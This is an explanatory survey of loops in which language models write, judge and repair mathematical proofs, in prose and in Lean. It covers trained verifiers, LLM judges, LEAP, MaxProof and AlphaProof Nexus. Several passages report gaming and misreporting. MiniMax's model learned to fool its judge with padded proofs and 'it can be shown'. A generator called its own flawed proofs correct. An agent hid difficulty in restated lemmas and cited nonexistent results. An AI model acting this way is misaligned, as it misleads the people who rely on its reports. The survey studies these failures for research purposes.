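The best argument for self-checking comes from puzzles such as Sudoku. Filling in the grid can take a long search, but checking it only means looking for repeated digits. Lu and colleagues found that verification helped most on tasks such as Sudoku, SAT, and the mathematics problems in GSM8K and the AIME, and helped less on questions about science, society and everyday facts. Checking whether a treaty was signed in 1648 takes the same knowledge as supplying the date.

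A quick check helps only if the model carries it out. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* objects that the argument from puzzles comes from the theory of algorithms and should not apply to language models insofar as they work by "approximate retrieval". A model working that way would recall what a correct solution usually looks like instead of checking each clause. The low damage rate that Stav and colleagues found on SAT suggests that recent models do something like the real check there. But in Lu and colleagues' tests, multiplying two large matrices was among the tasks that gained little, although a program can check the product quickly by applying both sides of the equation to a random list of numbers. A model that repeats the multiplication instead saves no work and can repeat its mistake.

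Mathematics falls between the two. A checker given only the final answer to an AIME problem, such as 601, usually has to solve the problem again. A written solution can be easier to check than to find, because the checker can read each step separately. However, every step may be correct even if the solution leaves out a case. To notice the omission, the checker has to know what a complete solution would contain.

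### Training a model to find its errors

A model that misses a flaw in a solution can often find it when it also sees a correct solution, since it then only has to compare the two. Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, use this advantage during training so that the model can later find flaws without seeing a correct solution.

The generator, the model that solves the problems, first attempts a problem. Two copies of a verifier model then receive the attempt, but only one, the "teacher", also sees a reference solution. The other, the "student", writes a verdict and explains what is wrong. At each word of this text, training moves the student's next-word probabilities towards the teacher's. Training also rewards the student for correct verdicts. The teacher and student start as the same model, so the method uses no stronger model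 or human marker, but the reference solutions are outside information.

At test time, no references are available. The generator writes a solution, the trained verifier accepts it or explains what is wrong, and the generator revises rejected solutions for up to 20 rounds. Wu and Raghunathan tested this loop with Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on about 300 mathematics problems that it rarely or never solved in one attempt. On the "hard" half, the loop reached 20.6% with an untrained verifier and 27.4% with the trained one. On the "hardest" half, where the model had failed all 32 initial attempts, training the verifier about doubled the final score, to 5.5%. The much larger Qwen3-32B scored 17.8% and 2.7% on the two halves, but it had only one attempt at each problem. On the hardest science questions, the trained verifier raised accuracy from 1.5% to 21.0%, and an untrained one raised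 it to 2.1%.

The training improved both the verifier's verdicts and its explanations. The untrained verifier gave higher scores from round to round while accuracy stayed flat. When both verifiers accepted the same share of solutions, the trained one's precision was three to five times as high. To test the explanations alone, Wu and Raghunathan varied them while supplying perfect verdicts. On the hard problems, the untrained verifier's explanations added 5.2 points compared with only saying that the solution was wrong, and the trained verifier's added another 3.2.

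They then trained the generator inside the loop, rewarding it when its final revision was correct. Ordinary reinforcement learning had already stopped improving it. After the new training, they tested its first attempts without the verifier. Accuracy had risen from 36.7% to 47.7% on the hard problems and from 10.7% to 14.7% on the hardest, while the same amount of additional ordinary training produced no improvement.

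The generator achieved most of this lasting gain without the trained verifier. Across both sets, first-attempt accuracy rose from 23.7% to 31.2% when the generator practised with the trained verifier, and to 29.8% when it practised on its own reviews. The self-reviewing version used no reference solutions, though stored answers still determined its reward. The trained verifier made more difference when the loop also ran at test time. After 20 rounds of revision, accuracy reached 43.3% with the trained verifier and 39.4% when the generator reviewed itself.

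## How well do loops of writing and review work for proofs in ordinary language?

Proofs in ordinary language leave out steps that a trained reader can supply. A program cannot check them by fixed rules, because deciding whether a missing step is obvious or hides a gap takes judgement. Comparing a proof with a stored answer doesn't help either, because two correct proofs of the same theorem can have almost nothing in common. Translating the proof into Lean makes a formal check possible, but *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025) points out that formal proofs are often long and take special training to read. A scaffold that keeps the proof in prose has to rely on a language-model judge instead.

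### One model as author and referee

Huang and Yang built their scaffold for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), an annual competition for school students with six problems, each worth seven points and requiring a full proof. In the scaffold, a single model writes, judges and repairs the proof, with different instructions for each task and no web search or code.

The model first writes a draft, under instructions to put rigour ahead of the final answer and to present partial results if it cannot find a complete proof. Most of the drafts were poor. Gemini 2.5 Pro could use at most 32,768 tokens (words or pieces of words) for reasoning in one call, and it almost always reached that limit.

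In the next stage, self-improvement, the model reviews its draft and tries to improve it. Huang and Yang value this stage mainly because it gives the model a second reasoning budget. It therefore differs from the reviews in the last section, where the model had usually finished its answer and only had to decide whether to change it.

A fresh call then turns the model into a grader, which checks the proof step by step and writes an error report. The instructions forbid it to correct anything. It has to class each fault as one of two kinds:

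- A critical error breaks the argument. An example is concluding from A > B and C > D that A − C > B − D, which fails for 5 > 4 and 3 > 1. The grader skips everything that depends on the error but still checks independent parts, such as other cases.
- A justification gap is a step that may be true but lacks a sufficient argument. The grader assumes the step and reads on, so one report can cover the whole proof.

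An optional further call reviews the report and deletes mistaken complaints. The model then repairs the proof, and the scaffold sends it back to the grader. If the model disagrees with a complaint, its instructions encourage it to reword the passage so that it is less likely to be misread again.

The scaffold accepts a proof only if it passes the grader five times, and rejects it if critical errors or major gaps keep turning up. Huang and Yang did not measure the grader's error rates, but they observed that it seldom missed a critical error and that running it again would probably catch one it had missed.

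### Five problems out of six

Huang and Yang's scaffold solved five of the six 2025 IMO problems with each of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5. They report that without it, the same models scored 31.6%, 21.4% and 38.1%, respectively.

Those baselines come from *MathArena* (Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025), a project that tests models on new competitions, and they already include a scaffold. Each model wrote 32 proofs per problem and judged a knockout tournament between them. Two human experts then graded the winning proof without knowing which model had written it. The final scores average four such runs. One expert also looked at some of the unselected proofs and estimated that the models would have scored below 10% without the tournament.

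The two sets of figures are hard to compare because the baselines are shares of the 42 points, with credit for partial progress, while five out of six is a count of problems. (It equals 83.3%, although Huang and Yang print 85.7%.) The January 2026 version of *MathArena* also gives Grok-4 only 5 points, or 12%. More importantly, Huang and Yang name no outside grader for their IMO proofs, which they published in full as evidence. They also ran the scaffold "some number of times" on each problem, so it is unclear how much computation each success took. Their first solutions to Problems 1 and 2 used hints to try induction and to use coordinates. Later runs succeeded without the hints but used more computation.

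Better evidence comes from the 2025 International Mathematics Competition for University Students, which took place after the code's release. MathArena, an outside group, tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on it with and without the published scaffold. Huang and Yang report that the scaffold scored 94.5%, which would have placed third among 434 human contestants, while Gemini alone scored 57.7% and would have placed 92nd. However, the scaffold used far more computation.

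No model solved Problem 6 of the IMO, which is to find the fewest rectangular tiles that cover a large grid while leaving one square bare in every row and column. Gemini found an easy arrangement with 4,048 tiles and tried to prove that no arrangement used fewer. It divided the grid into the squares to the left of the bare ones and the squares to the right, and assumed that each tile lay entirely in one region, but a tile that spans several rows can cross between them. No revision could have fixed the proof, because fewer than 4,048 tiles are enough.

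### Training the judge

Huang and Yang used general-purpose models with careful instructions, whereas DeepSeek trained a model to judge proofs. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) explain in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that rewarding correct final answers does not teach a model to recognise a bad proof. Models trained that way often labelled obviously flawed proofs as valid.

Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 competition problems, generated proofs for them, and had mathematicians mark a sample. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound proof with minor errors or omissions got 0.5, and a fatally flawed one got 0. The judge then learned by reinforcement learning to list a proof's faults and give it a mark. If s is the expert's mark and s′ the judge's, the reward for a properly formatted report was

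1 − |s′ − s|

Under this reward, a judge that gives a flawed proof the right mark earns full reward even if the faults it lists don't exist. Its reports would be useless for repairing proofs, because the proof writer would try to fix errors that aren't there. Shao and colleagues therefore had experts mark the judge's reports too, and used these marks to train a second judge that checks whether the listed faults are real and whether they justify the mark. They multiplied the first judge's reward by the second judge's score, which raised the average quality of the reports from 0.85 to 0.96 and left the accuracy of the marks unchanged. The quality figures come from the second judge, so they partly measure how well the first judge learned to get high scores from it.

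The model that wrote the proofs had a problem of its own. When asked to write a proof and assess it in the same reply, it tended to declare the proof correct even if the trained judge could easily find flaws. Shao and colleagues changed its reward to

0.76 × (mark for the proof) + 0.24 × (score for the self-assessment)

A worthless proof now earns 0.24 if the model describes its faults accurately, and nothing if the model calls it perfect.

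As the author improved, its mistakes became harder to spot, and the judge needed new examples to learn from. Shao and colleagues produced these by generating many reports on each new proof and having the second judge check the reported faults, which is easier than finding them. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human marking entirely.

For the hardest problems, one model both wrote and judged the proofs. It began with 64 proofs and wrote 64 reports on each. In every later round, the scaffold paired each of the 64 best proofs with eight reports and asked for one revision per pair, producing 512 new proofs. The scaffold stopped when a proof passed all 64 checks, or after 16 rounds.

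Mathematical experts marked the system's highest-scoring proofs. The system solved five of the six IMO 2025 problems and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an American undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. The successful proofs had passed all 64 checks. When the system failed to solve a problem, it could usually identify the real faults in its proof. On these few competitions, a user could have told from the checks which proofs to trust.

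### Learning to fool the judge

Training against a judge can also teach a model to exploit the judge's weaknesses. This happened to another Chinese company, MiniMax, when it trained its M2 series of models with rewards from a single judge that used a marking scheme. The scores rose steadily while the proofs grew from about 3,500 to 10,000 characters and most came to use the same headings. At the hardest point of an argument, the model would write "it can be shown" instead of proving the step.

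MiniMax's blog post *MaxProof* compares the scores a judge gave proofs during training with those from an independent scorer. The share of proofs that the judge scored high but the independent scorer scored low rose from 2.9% to 8.0%. The judge had not changed, but the model had learned to write more of the flawed proofs that the judge would accept, so an error rate measured before training would have been out of date by the end.

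For the next model, M3, the team prioritized limiting false acceptances over overall accuracy. *MaxProof* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that a false rejection usually wastes one proof, but a false acceptance becomes an example for the model to imitate. In the new design, simple rules give zero to empty or overlong proofs, and another model strips out standard headings and opening phrases. Three judges then mark what is left. Two follow a marking scheme, the third looks for errors without one, and only the lowest mark counts.

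M3 learned to write, judge and repair proofs, and the MaxProof scaffold uses it in all three roles. The search begins with 32 proofs. M3 judges each one four times, and the scaffold keeps the lowest mark and the criticism that came with it. In each round, the scaffold picks four of the best proofs, avoiding near-duplicates, and has M3 write two new versions of each, a "patch" and a "rewrite". The patch corrects the listed errors and preserves the rest. The rewrite tries a different approach, in case the errors mean the current one is stuck. Both prompts include short summaries of the other attempts, so that M3 can use their ideas and avoid approaches that failed.

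The search ends when two proofs have perfect marks or after ten rounds, which produce 112 proofs in total. The top four then enter a knockout tournament in which M3 compares them in pairs, with three votes per match. The scaffold returns the winner.

A knockout needs one fewer comparison than there are proofs, so 256 proofs take 255 comparisons, while comparing every pair would take 32,640. *MaxProof* uses marking and comparison at different stages, and *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) found that combining them also works with hundreds of proofs. A knockout produced a shortlist, from which a judge chose a correct proof half the time.

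MaxProof scored 35 out of 42 on IMO 2025 and 36 out of 42 on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, both above the human gold-medal threshold. Engineer's Codex, a newsletter, reports that M3 scored 27 and 26 without the search. MaxProof lost some of the remaining points because, on one problem in the American contest, its final tournament chose a worse proof than one the search had already found.

These scores may also depend on how the proofs are marked. LLM Stats' *IMO 2025*, a leaderboard that lists M3's 35 points, describes a method in which two models mark each proof against human marking schemes and the lower mark counts. Such graders may miss the same flaws as the judge in the loop. Google DeepMind (2025) also reported 35 points for its Gemini Deep Think system on the same six problems, but the IMO's own coordinators marked those proofs.

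### Judges against human graders

*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) measured how often language models agree with human experts on whether a proof is correct. Two frontier models and four smaller open models judged model-written olympiad proofs from three collections that experts had marked. Where the marks ran from 0 to 7, only a 7 counted as correct.

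Naik and colleagues mainly measure balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct proofs a judge accepts and the share of flawed proofs it rejects. A judge that accepts everything scores 50%. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best with 87.7%, and Qwen3.5-35B did worst with 76.6%. They also had each model judge every proof three times and counted how often all three verdicts agreed. The smaller models were up to about 10 percentage points less accurate than the frontier models and up to 25 points less consistent.

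False acceptances account for nearly all of the difference in accuracy between the smaller models and the frontier models. On average, the smaller models' rate of accepting flawed proofs was 13.3 percentage points higher, while the two groups' false rejection rates were within about a point of each other.

Two cases from GPT-OSS-120B, one of the smaller models, show how this happens. In one, it repeated a proof's invalid step in its own working and approved it. In the other, it supplied a missing argument itself and passed the proof as if the author had included that argument. Huang and Yang's ban on filling gaps guards against this second mistake. MiniMax tells its judge to separate what the proof contains from what the judge has inferred, and counts this among the changes that helped most. Naik and colleagues instead found a prompt that makes use of the tendency to fill gaps, by asking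 the judge to repair the proof and reject it if the repair was more than trivial.

The wording of the judge's instructions can matter more than the choice of model. A strict step-by-step prompt reduced GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27.3 points because it led the model to reject many correct proofs. This is possibly because a judge that checks each step in isolation may miss its justification elsewhere in the proof.

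Naik and colleagues then used an AI coding agent to search for better prompts. It found twelve that together helped GPT-OSS-120B identify nearly all of 140 known errors, although the strictest found only 108 by itself. These prompts were too strict to use alone, since some rejected more than a third of correct proofs. The final version makes twelve calls using eight different prompts and accepts a proof if at least eight calls approve it. On one collection, this raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2% and its consistency from 76.8% to 92.0%, about level with the frontier models. This shows that the small model can check these proofs about as well as a frontier model, but it needed twelve calls to do what a frontier model did in one, so the result doesn't show that it is cheaper to use.

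A judge can reach the right verdict on a whole proof for the wrong reason, which matters in a loop that uses the judge's criticism to make repairs. *Hard2Verify* instead tests judges on individual steps of frontier models' answers to recent olympiad problems. It counts a step as wrong if the step contains a mistake or depends on an earlier mistake. To do well, a judge has to find where the argument first fails and trace which later steps depend on that failure.

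School olympiads cover a narrow range of mathematics. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) extends the comparison between judges and human experts to university-level proofs, and calls the difference an "alignment gap". University proofs rely more on published theorems, so a judge also has to determine whether a cited theorem exists and what conditions it requires. Balunović and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro often cited nonexistent theorems when it could not find a valid proof.

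### Why one acceptance is not enough

The formula for an imperfect verifier converts these error rates into the chance that an accepted proof is right when a loop stops at the first acceptance. If a judge is wrong equally often about right and flawed proofs, its accuracy on each kind equals its balanced accuracy, and the formula gives the following chances.

| Share of attempts that are right | Accepted proof is right, judge at 76.6% | Accepted proof is right, judge at 87.7% |
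|---|---|---|
| 50% | 77% | 88% |
| 20% | 45% | 64% |
| 5% | 15% | 27% |
| 1% | 3% | 7% |

On a problem that the model solves one time in twenty, a simple loop using even the best judge in the test would accept a wrong proof about three times out of four. The smaller models would do worse as judges than the table suggests, because their errors tend to be accepting wrong proofs.

A scaffold can require a proof to pass five checks by the better judge. If the judge's errors were independent from one check to the next, a flawed proof would pass all five about three times in 100,000, and an accepted proof would be right more than 99% of the time, even in the bottom row. The scaffold would also reject nearly half of all correct proofs, which is acceptable if it can write more.

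But a judge's errors on the same proof are not independent. Qwen3.5-35B had a balanced accuracy of 75.5%, so its three verdicts on a proof would have agreed about 45% of the time if its errors were independent. They agreed 76.8% of the time, so the model must often have repeated a wrong verdict. If a judge always accepts the same 4% of flawed proofs, and 5% of attempts are correct, then at most 57% of accepted proofs are correct, however many passing verdicts the scaffold requires.

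Repair may make this worse. Naik and colleagues tested judges on proofs that had not been revised to satisfy them. In a loop, the author rewrites each rejected proof to answer the judge's objections, and any flaw the judge cannot detect survives every round. The M2 training run showed a strong form of this effect. The effect should be weaker in a loop that revises text without training the model, but such a loop still selects for flaws the judge cannot detect.

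All the large systems therefore require a proof to pass more than one review. This includes the system in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), which uses three versions of NVIDIA's Nemotron model to write up to 192 revisions per round.

| System | Stops when | If that never happens |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and Yang | a proof passes five checks | rejects the proof |
| Shao and colleagues | a proof passes 64 checks out of 64 | stops after 16 rounds |
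| Chen and colleagues | two proofs have perfect marks, each from four checks | returns the tournament winner after ten rounds |
| *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* | a panel of judges accepts a proof unanimously | stops after a fixed number of rounds |

Chen and colleagues require two proofs judged perfect because two false acceptances are less likely than one. This helps less when both proofs derive from the same earlier proof, since they may share its flaw. Varying the judge addresses the problem more directly, either by using a panel of models or by using several prompts that each have the judge check for a different kind of error. Judges trained on similar data may still make the same mistakes.

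The last column of the table matters as much for precision. MaxProof always returns a proof, even if none has passed its judge. That is sensible in an olympiad, where a bad proof loses no points and a partial one can earn some. A scaffold that can reject its own best attempt would often be better under First Proof's negative marking, or for a mathematician who plans to build on the result.

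## What does a proof checker inside the loop add?

A judge that reads proofs in ordinary language accepts some wrong ones, and on a hard problem the wrong proofs it accepts can easily outnumber the right ones. If the model writes its proofs in Lean, Lean can replace that judge in the loop. Lean almost never accepts an invalid proof, so the scaffold can keep trying for as long as the budget lasts. Someone still has to check that the formal statement matches the intended one.

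The drawback is that the model has to write Lean. *LEAP* (Kung, Song et al., 2026) measured how hard this is with Lean-IMO-Bench, 60 olympiad-style problems whose statements Lean experts translated by hand. Half are in a Basic set, which goes up to medium IMO difficulty, and half are in an Advanced set, which goes up to the hardest IMO problems. When Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had to write a complete Lean proof in one reply, it succeeded 4.6% of the time on Basic and 0.2% on Advanced. The older Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored 55.2% and 17.6% on the same problems when it wrote proofs in ordinary language, which human experts marked.

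Kung and colleagues also gave Gemini 3.1 Pro a correct proof in ordinary language and asked it only to translate the proof into code. Its success rate stayed at 4.6% on the Basic set and rose to just 0.8% on the Advanced set. Having the proof barely helped, so the main obstacle was writing code that compiles.

### What the error messages contain

One bad line is enough to make Lean reject a proof of several hundred lines, but the rejection comes with an explanation. Li, Tian and Wang (2026), in *Compile to Compress*, sorted the errors in proofs by Kimina-Prover, a small model trained to write Lean. On MiniF2F, a benchmark of formalised competition problems, three messages accounted for just over half of the errors:

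- "linarith failed to find a contradiction" (22.6%): a tactic for linear inequalities could not derive the goal from the facts it had.
- "unknown identifier" (16.3%): the proof uses a name, such as that of a theorem, that Lean does not recognise.
- "unsolved goals" (13.6%): the proof ended with something still to prove.

Each message from the proof checker can be used to find a repair, such as adding an inequality, looking up the right name in mathlib or dealing with a remaining case. Li and colleagues argue that a model can learn a repair on one problem and use it on another, because the same few messages come up in proofs of unrelated theorems. Sampling again doesn't use these messages. Kimina-Prover solved 10 problems from PutnamBench, a collection of formalised Putnam problems, with 64 attempts at each, and the same number with 256.

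The checker's error messages only partly diagnose a failed proof. Linarith reports the same error whether the proof has left out a fact or the inequality is false and no repair exists.

A model in the loop can also use the placeholder `sorry` to postpone a difficult step. The scaffold in *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (Requena, Letson and colleagues, 2026) gives the model the exact goal left to prove at each `sorry`.

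### How LEAP works

LEAP is a scaffold from Google that uses a general-purpose model for all the writing and Lean for the checking. The model first attempts a direct proof by writing an informal proof, translating it into Lean, reading the compiler's errors and revising. It can use a search tool to find theorems in mathlib.

If this fails, LEAP tries to break the problem up. The model writes a plan, called a blueprint, that names lemmas from which the theorem would follow, then turns it into a Lean sketch. The sketch must prove the main theorem but may use `sorry` in place of proofs of the new lemmas. If Lean accepts the sketch, the theorem follows from the lemmas, and each lemma goes through the same cycle as the original problem.

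One problem in the Basic set starts with an infinite sequence of integers c₀, c₁, c₂ and so on, where c₀ is not zero. The task is to show that for some k, the polynomial c₀ + c₁x + … + cₖxᵏ has fewer than k distinct real roots. LEAP's sketch defines K = c₁² − 2c₀c₂, chooses a particular k, and assumes for contradiction that the polynomial does not have fewer than k roots. It relies on four lemmas:

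- Under that assumption, the polynomial has exactly k distinct real roots and its degree is k.
- If k is at least 2 and the polynomial has k distinct real roots and degree k, then k ≤ K.
- The chosen k is at least 2.
- The chosen k is greater than K.

Together they give both k ≤ K and k > K, which is impossible. Lean can confirm this reasoning before any of the lemmas has a proof.

Most of the mathematics is in the second lemma, for which LEAP wrote another blueprint with seven smaller lemmas. For each root, the proof multiplies cₖ by all the other roots. The squares of these k products add up to K. The product of the squares is the square of a non-zero integer, so it is at least 1. The average of positive numbers is never less than their geometric mean, so the average square is at least 1, and K is at least k.

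LEAP keeps its goals and sketches in what Kung and colleagues call an AND-OR graph. A goal can have several competing sketches, and only one has to succeed, but a sketch succeeds only when all its lemmas have proofs. If one lemma is too hard, LEAP can try another sketch without losing the lemmas it has already proved. It can also use the same lemma in several places. Before adding a sketch, it checks that the new links do not make the argument circular.

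As in the Tower of Hanoi experiment, checking the pieces separately keeps one failure from invalidating the rest. But the prompt in that experiment supplied the strategy, while LEAP's model has to find the lemmas itself.

### From 4.6% to 83.3%

Kung and colleagues tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on Lean-IMO-Bench with successively more of this machinery.

| Method | Basic set | Advanced set |
|---|---|---|
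| Single attempt, averaged over 128 | 4.6% | 0.2% |
| 128 independent attempts (pass@128) | 20.0% | 3.3% |
| One attempt and up to 20 revisions using Lean's errors | 36.6% | not reported |
| LEAP with decomposition but no shared lemmas | 73.3% | 40.0% |
| Full LEAP | 83.3% | 56.7% |

Each set has 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 percentage points. On the Basic set, 128 independent attempts solved six problems, while one attempt with at most 20 revisions solved eleven. A revision may take more compute than a fresh attempt because the model also reads the old proof and its errors, but the revising model had about a sixth as many tries. Many more fresh attempts would not have been a promising alternative, because the single-attempt average implies that Gemini solved those six problems about 23% of the time, and it failed all 128 attempts at each of the other 24.

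The jump from 36.6% to 73.3% is harder to interpret, because it combines decomposition with more computation. Full LEAP had two rollouts per problem, and each rollout can include many attempts at many lemmas. Kung and colleagues do not report how much computation these runs used. On the Putnam problems, LEAP used from 140,000 to 10 million tokens per problem. A simple revision loop with the same budget would probably have solved more than eleven Basic problems, but nobody has measured how many more.

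Sharing lemmas helped solve three more Basic problems and five more Advanced ones. The net gain of eight across both sets is less likely to be luck than the gain of three on Basic alone, though the runs were not repeated.

Almost all of LEAP's failures were in geometry and combinatorics. It solved every Basic problem outside geometry, but only one of the six geometry problems. On the Advanced set, it solved all 14 problems in algebra and number theory, two of the eight in combinatorics and one of the eight in geometry. No other system in the comparison solved more than one geometry problem in either set. Kung and colleagues attribute the poor geometry results to the difficulty of expressing olympiad geometry in Lean without specialised libraries. The overall percentages therefore depend heavily on how many geometry problems the benchmark includes.

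The contrast was greatest on the 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam competition, where the median human score was 2 out of 120. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved none of them in 128 attempts at each, while LEAP solved all 12 with at most two rollouts per problem.

### Some models make poor use of the errors

Kung and colleagues also gave compiler feedback to Goedel-Prover-V2-32B, an open model trained specifically to prove theorems in Lean. It solved three Basic problems with 128 independent attempts and two with one attempt and up to 20 revisions. The same change raised Gemini's total from six problems to eleven. Goedel-Prover's drop of one problem, with far fewer tries, does not show that the feedback hurt its performance.

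This is surprising because Goedel-Prover-V2's developers had built in the ability to repair proofs using Lean's error messages. Kung and colleagues suggest that a long series of revisions also depends on more general abilities, such as interpreting errors and keeping track of earlier attempts. A general-purpose model may be better at these even if it writes worse Lean.

Refinement also depends on the quality of the first draft. *Prover Agent* (2025) tested refinement with different numbers of initial drafts. With only one or ten, even 100 rounds of refinement left the success rate well below that of plain resampling. With 50 or 100, refinement solved problems that resampling did not, since resampling had levelled off after about 80 attempts. A revision tends to keep the approach of the draft it corrects, so a scaffold that starts refining a poor draft too early can use its whole budget on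 it.

Models can learn to use the compiler's error messages better. Li and colleagues trained Kimina-Prover and Goedel-Prover-V2 on failed proofs, each paired with its error messages and a correct proof of the same theorem. The models then tried to repair their own failed proofs, and the successful repairs became new training data. For each revision, the model saw only the latest proof and its errors, which kept the prompt short. Another trained model chose whether to revise an earlier attempt or start again. Both provers improved and achieved the best published PutnamBench results for models of about their size and budget.

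Even a small model can learn this kind of repair. *Learning to Repair Lean Proofs from Compiler Feedback* (Wang, Chess and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset of 260,000 broken proofs with error messages, explanations and corrections. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on it was better at repairing a proof in one try than the strongest open model in the comparison.

Evidence from outside Google also suggests that feedback helps strong general-purpose models. Requena and colleagues built a scaffold around Claude Opus 4.5 one part at a time and tested each version on 100 PutnamBench problems. Returning Lean's errors to the model produced the largest improvement, even though it could see only its most recent attempt. The model tended to repeat older mistakes, so giving it a longer memory helped second most. A short set of notes that the model updated after each attempt worked best. With these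 notes, it proved 7% more theorems at a 20% lower cost than when it was shown its last five attempts in full. Search tools helped less, even though misused or misremembered mathlib theorems and tactics were the largest source of errors.

### The same model in another scaffold

Unlike LEAP, which prescribes the order of work, *Numina-Lean-Agent* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) leaves most of that order to the model. It connects Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, to tools for compiling Lean, searching Lean's libraries and consulting other models, and the agent chooses which tool to use and when. With Claude Opus 4.5, the system solved all 12 Putnam 2025 problems.

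Kung and colleagues ran two versions of this scaffold on Lean-IMO-Bench, the usual one and one they adapted to use only Gemini 3.1 Pro. They also tested Hilbert, an earlier scaffold in which Gemini plans the proof and Goedel-Prover-V2 writes much of the Lean.

| Scaffold | Models | Basic set | Advanced set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hilbert | Gemini 3.1 Pro and Goedel-Prover-V2 | 36.6% | 6.6% |
| Numina | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.3% | 23.3% |
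| Numina | Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.7% | 43.3% |
| LEAP | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.3% | 56.7% |
| LEAP | Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.0% | not reported |

With Gemini alone, LEAP leads Numina on the Basic set by 40 points, or 12 problems. When Opus does most of the work, the lead shrinks to 13 points, or four problems. Opus may be able to organise a long proof by itself, while Gemini needs LEAP to do it. Numina's scaffold may also have suited Gemini poorly, since Liu and colleagues designed it around Claude Code. These figures show that compiler feedback alone does not determine the score. They are weaker evidence about which scaffold is better, because LEAP's own developers ran the comparison and, although each system had two rollouts per problem, a rollout can use very different amounts of compute in different scaffolds.

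### A safer job for a language-model judge

Lean can confirm that a sketch is valid, but not that it makes the problem easier. A valid sketch can reduce a theorem to a lemma that is just as hard, or even to the theorem itself. LEAP therefore uses a language model to review each sketch before adding it to the graph. The model assesses whether the lemmas are relevant, easier than the original goal and likely to lead to a proof.

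A mistake by this reviewer does much less damage than a mistake by a judge that gives the final verdict. LEAP wastes computation if the reviewer approves a useless sketch, and may miss a solution if the reviewer rejects a good one. A false proof can't get through in either case, because every step still has to pass Lean.

Kung and colleagues tested LEAP with and without its reviewer on Putnam problem A5, the hardest of the 12 problems for LEAP. The full system solved it within two rollouts, but without the reviewer it failed in all eight rollouts. In one failed run, the model had to prove that two collections of permutations were the same size. It replaced each collection's name with its definition and stated the result as a lemma, then changed the definitions back into names and proposed the original statement as a new lemma. Lean accepted each step, and the model repeated this cycle until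 its budget ran out.

That failure shows what the reviewer is for, but a single problem cannot show how much it helps in general. If each rollout without the reviewer had a 20% chance of success, eight failures in a row would happen about one time in six.

### Open problems

Competition problems have known solutions, and people design them to be solvable in a few hours. Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, used a similar loop on questions that nobody was known to have answered. Their system, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus, comes in several versions. The basic agent works as follows:

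1. Gemini 3.1 Pro receives a Lean file with the target theorem and a `sorry` in place of the proof.
2. It edits the file, and Lean returns any errors after each edit.
3. When the session ends, a separate program checks that the theorem is unchanged and that the proof uses no forbidden axioms. If the file fails this check, the scaffold restores the previous version.
4. If the file passes but still contains a `sorry`, the model adds a comment on what it has learned, and a new session starts from there.

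Many copies of this agent can run at once without sharing anything, and all of them stop when one finds a proof.

In the full version, the copies share a pool of unfinished proofs. Lean cannot measure how close each one is to success, so a cheaper model ranks them seven at a time for plausibility, clarity and novelty. The scaffold converts these rankings into ratings like those of chess players. It usually continues from a highly rated proof but sometimes tries one that has been explored less. The agent can also send individual gaps to AlphaProof, an earlier DeepMind system trained to prove theorems in Lean. AlphaProof may return a proof, a disproof or neither. A disproof shows that the current plan depends on something false.

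The team ran the full agent on 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and his collaborators, with up to 3,000 sessions per problem. It solved nine, two of which had been open for 56 years. Another of the nine, from 1996, concerns sums of two numbers, one whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1 and one whose base-4 digits are all 0 or 1. The question is whether, for all large enough N, these sums make up at least some fixed positive share of the whole numbers up to N. The agent proved that they do not, using places where a power of 3 is close to a power of 4.

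It also tried to prove 492 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), which Gemini had translated into Lean. Human reviewers confirmed that 44 of the conjectures it proved had been translated correctly and had not been proved before.

These solve rates, 2.5% and 9%, would make an unchecked system almost useless. Suppose the agent had written one ordinary-language proof for each of the 344 Erdős problems it failed to solve, and a judge had accepted 5% of the wrong proofs. Mathematicians would have received about 17 false proofs along with at most nine real ones. With thousands of attempts per problem, they would have received far more false proofs. Because Lean checked the proofs, the failed searches produced no supposed proofs for anyone to read. Mathematicians only had to check that the formal statements matched the original questions.

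Tsoukalas and colleagues looked at the agent's highest-rated unfinished proofs for a sample of unsolved problems. The agent often put the whole difficulty into one unproved lemma that restated the theorem in slightly different words, even though the prompt told it not to. On several problems, it left a lemma unproved because it was supposedly an established result, but no such result existed. A reader could easily miss either move in an ordinary-language proof, but in Lean both leave a `sorry`, which marks the missing proof.

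### How much the simple loop can do

After the main run, Tsoukalas and colleagues gave the nine solved problems to the basic agent, and it solved them all. On two hard problems, including the one about base-3 and base-4 digits, the full agent was two to five times cheaper. On the rest, it was about half as cost-efficient as the simpler designs. Adding AlphaProof to the basic agent made a clear difference on two of the six problems in the main comparison.

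This test used only problems that the full agent had already solved, so the basic agent could match it but not beat it. Nobody ran the basic agent on the other 344, where it might have found a proof that the full agent missed. Kung and colleagues later reported that LEAP, also with Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved the same nine, but that comparison has the same limitation.

The loop still needed a capable model. The basic agent solved none of the nine problems with either of two smaller Gemini models, and AlphaProof alone also solved none. The cost of a few hundred dollars per solved problem excludes what the team spent on the 344 failures, which was necessary to find out which problems the agent could solve.

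### Aristotle, Axiom and Numina

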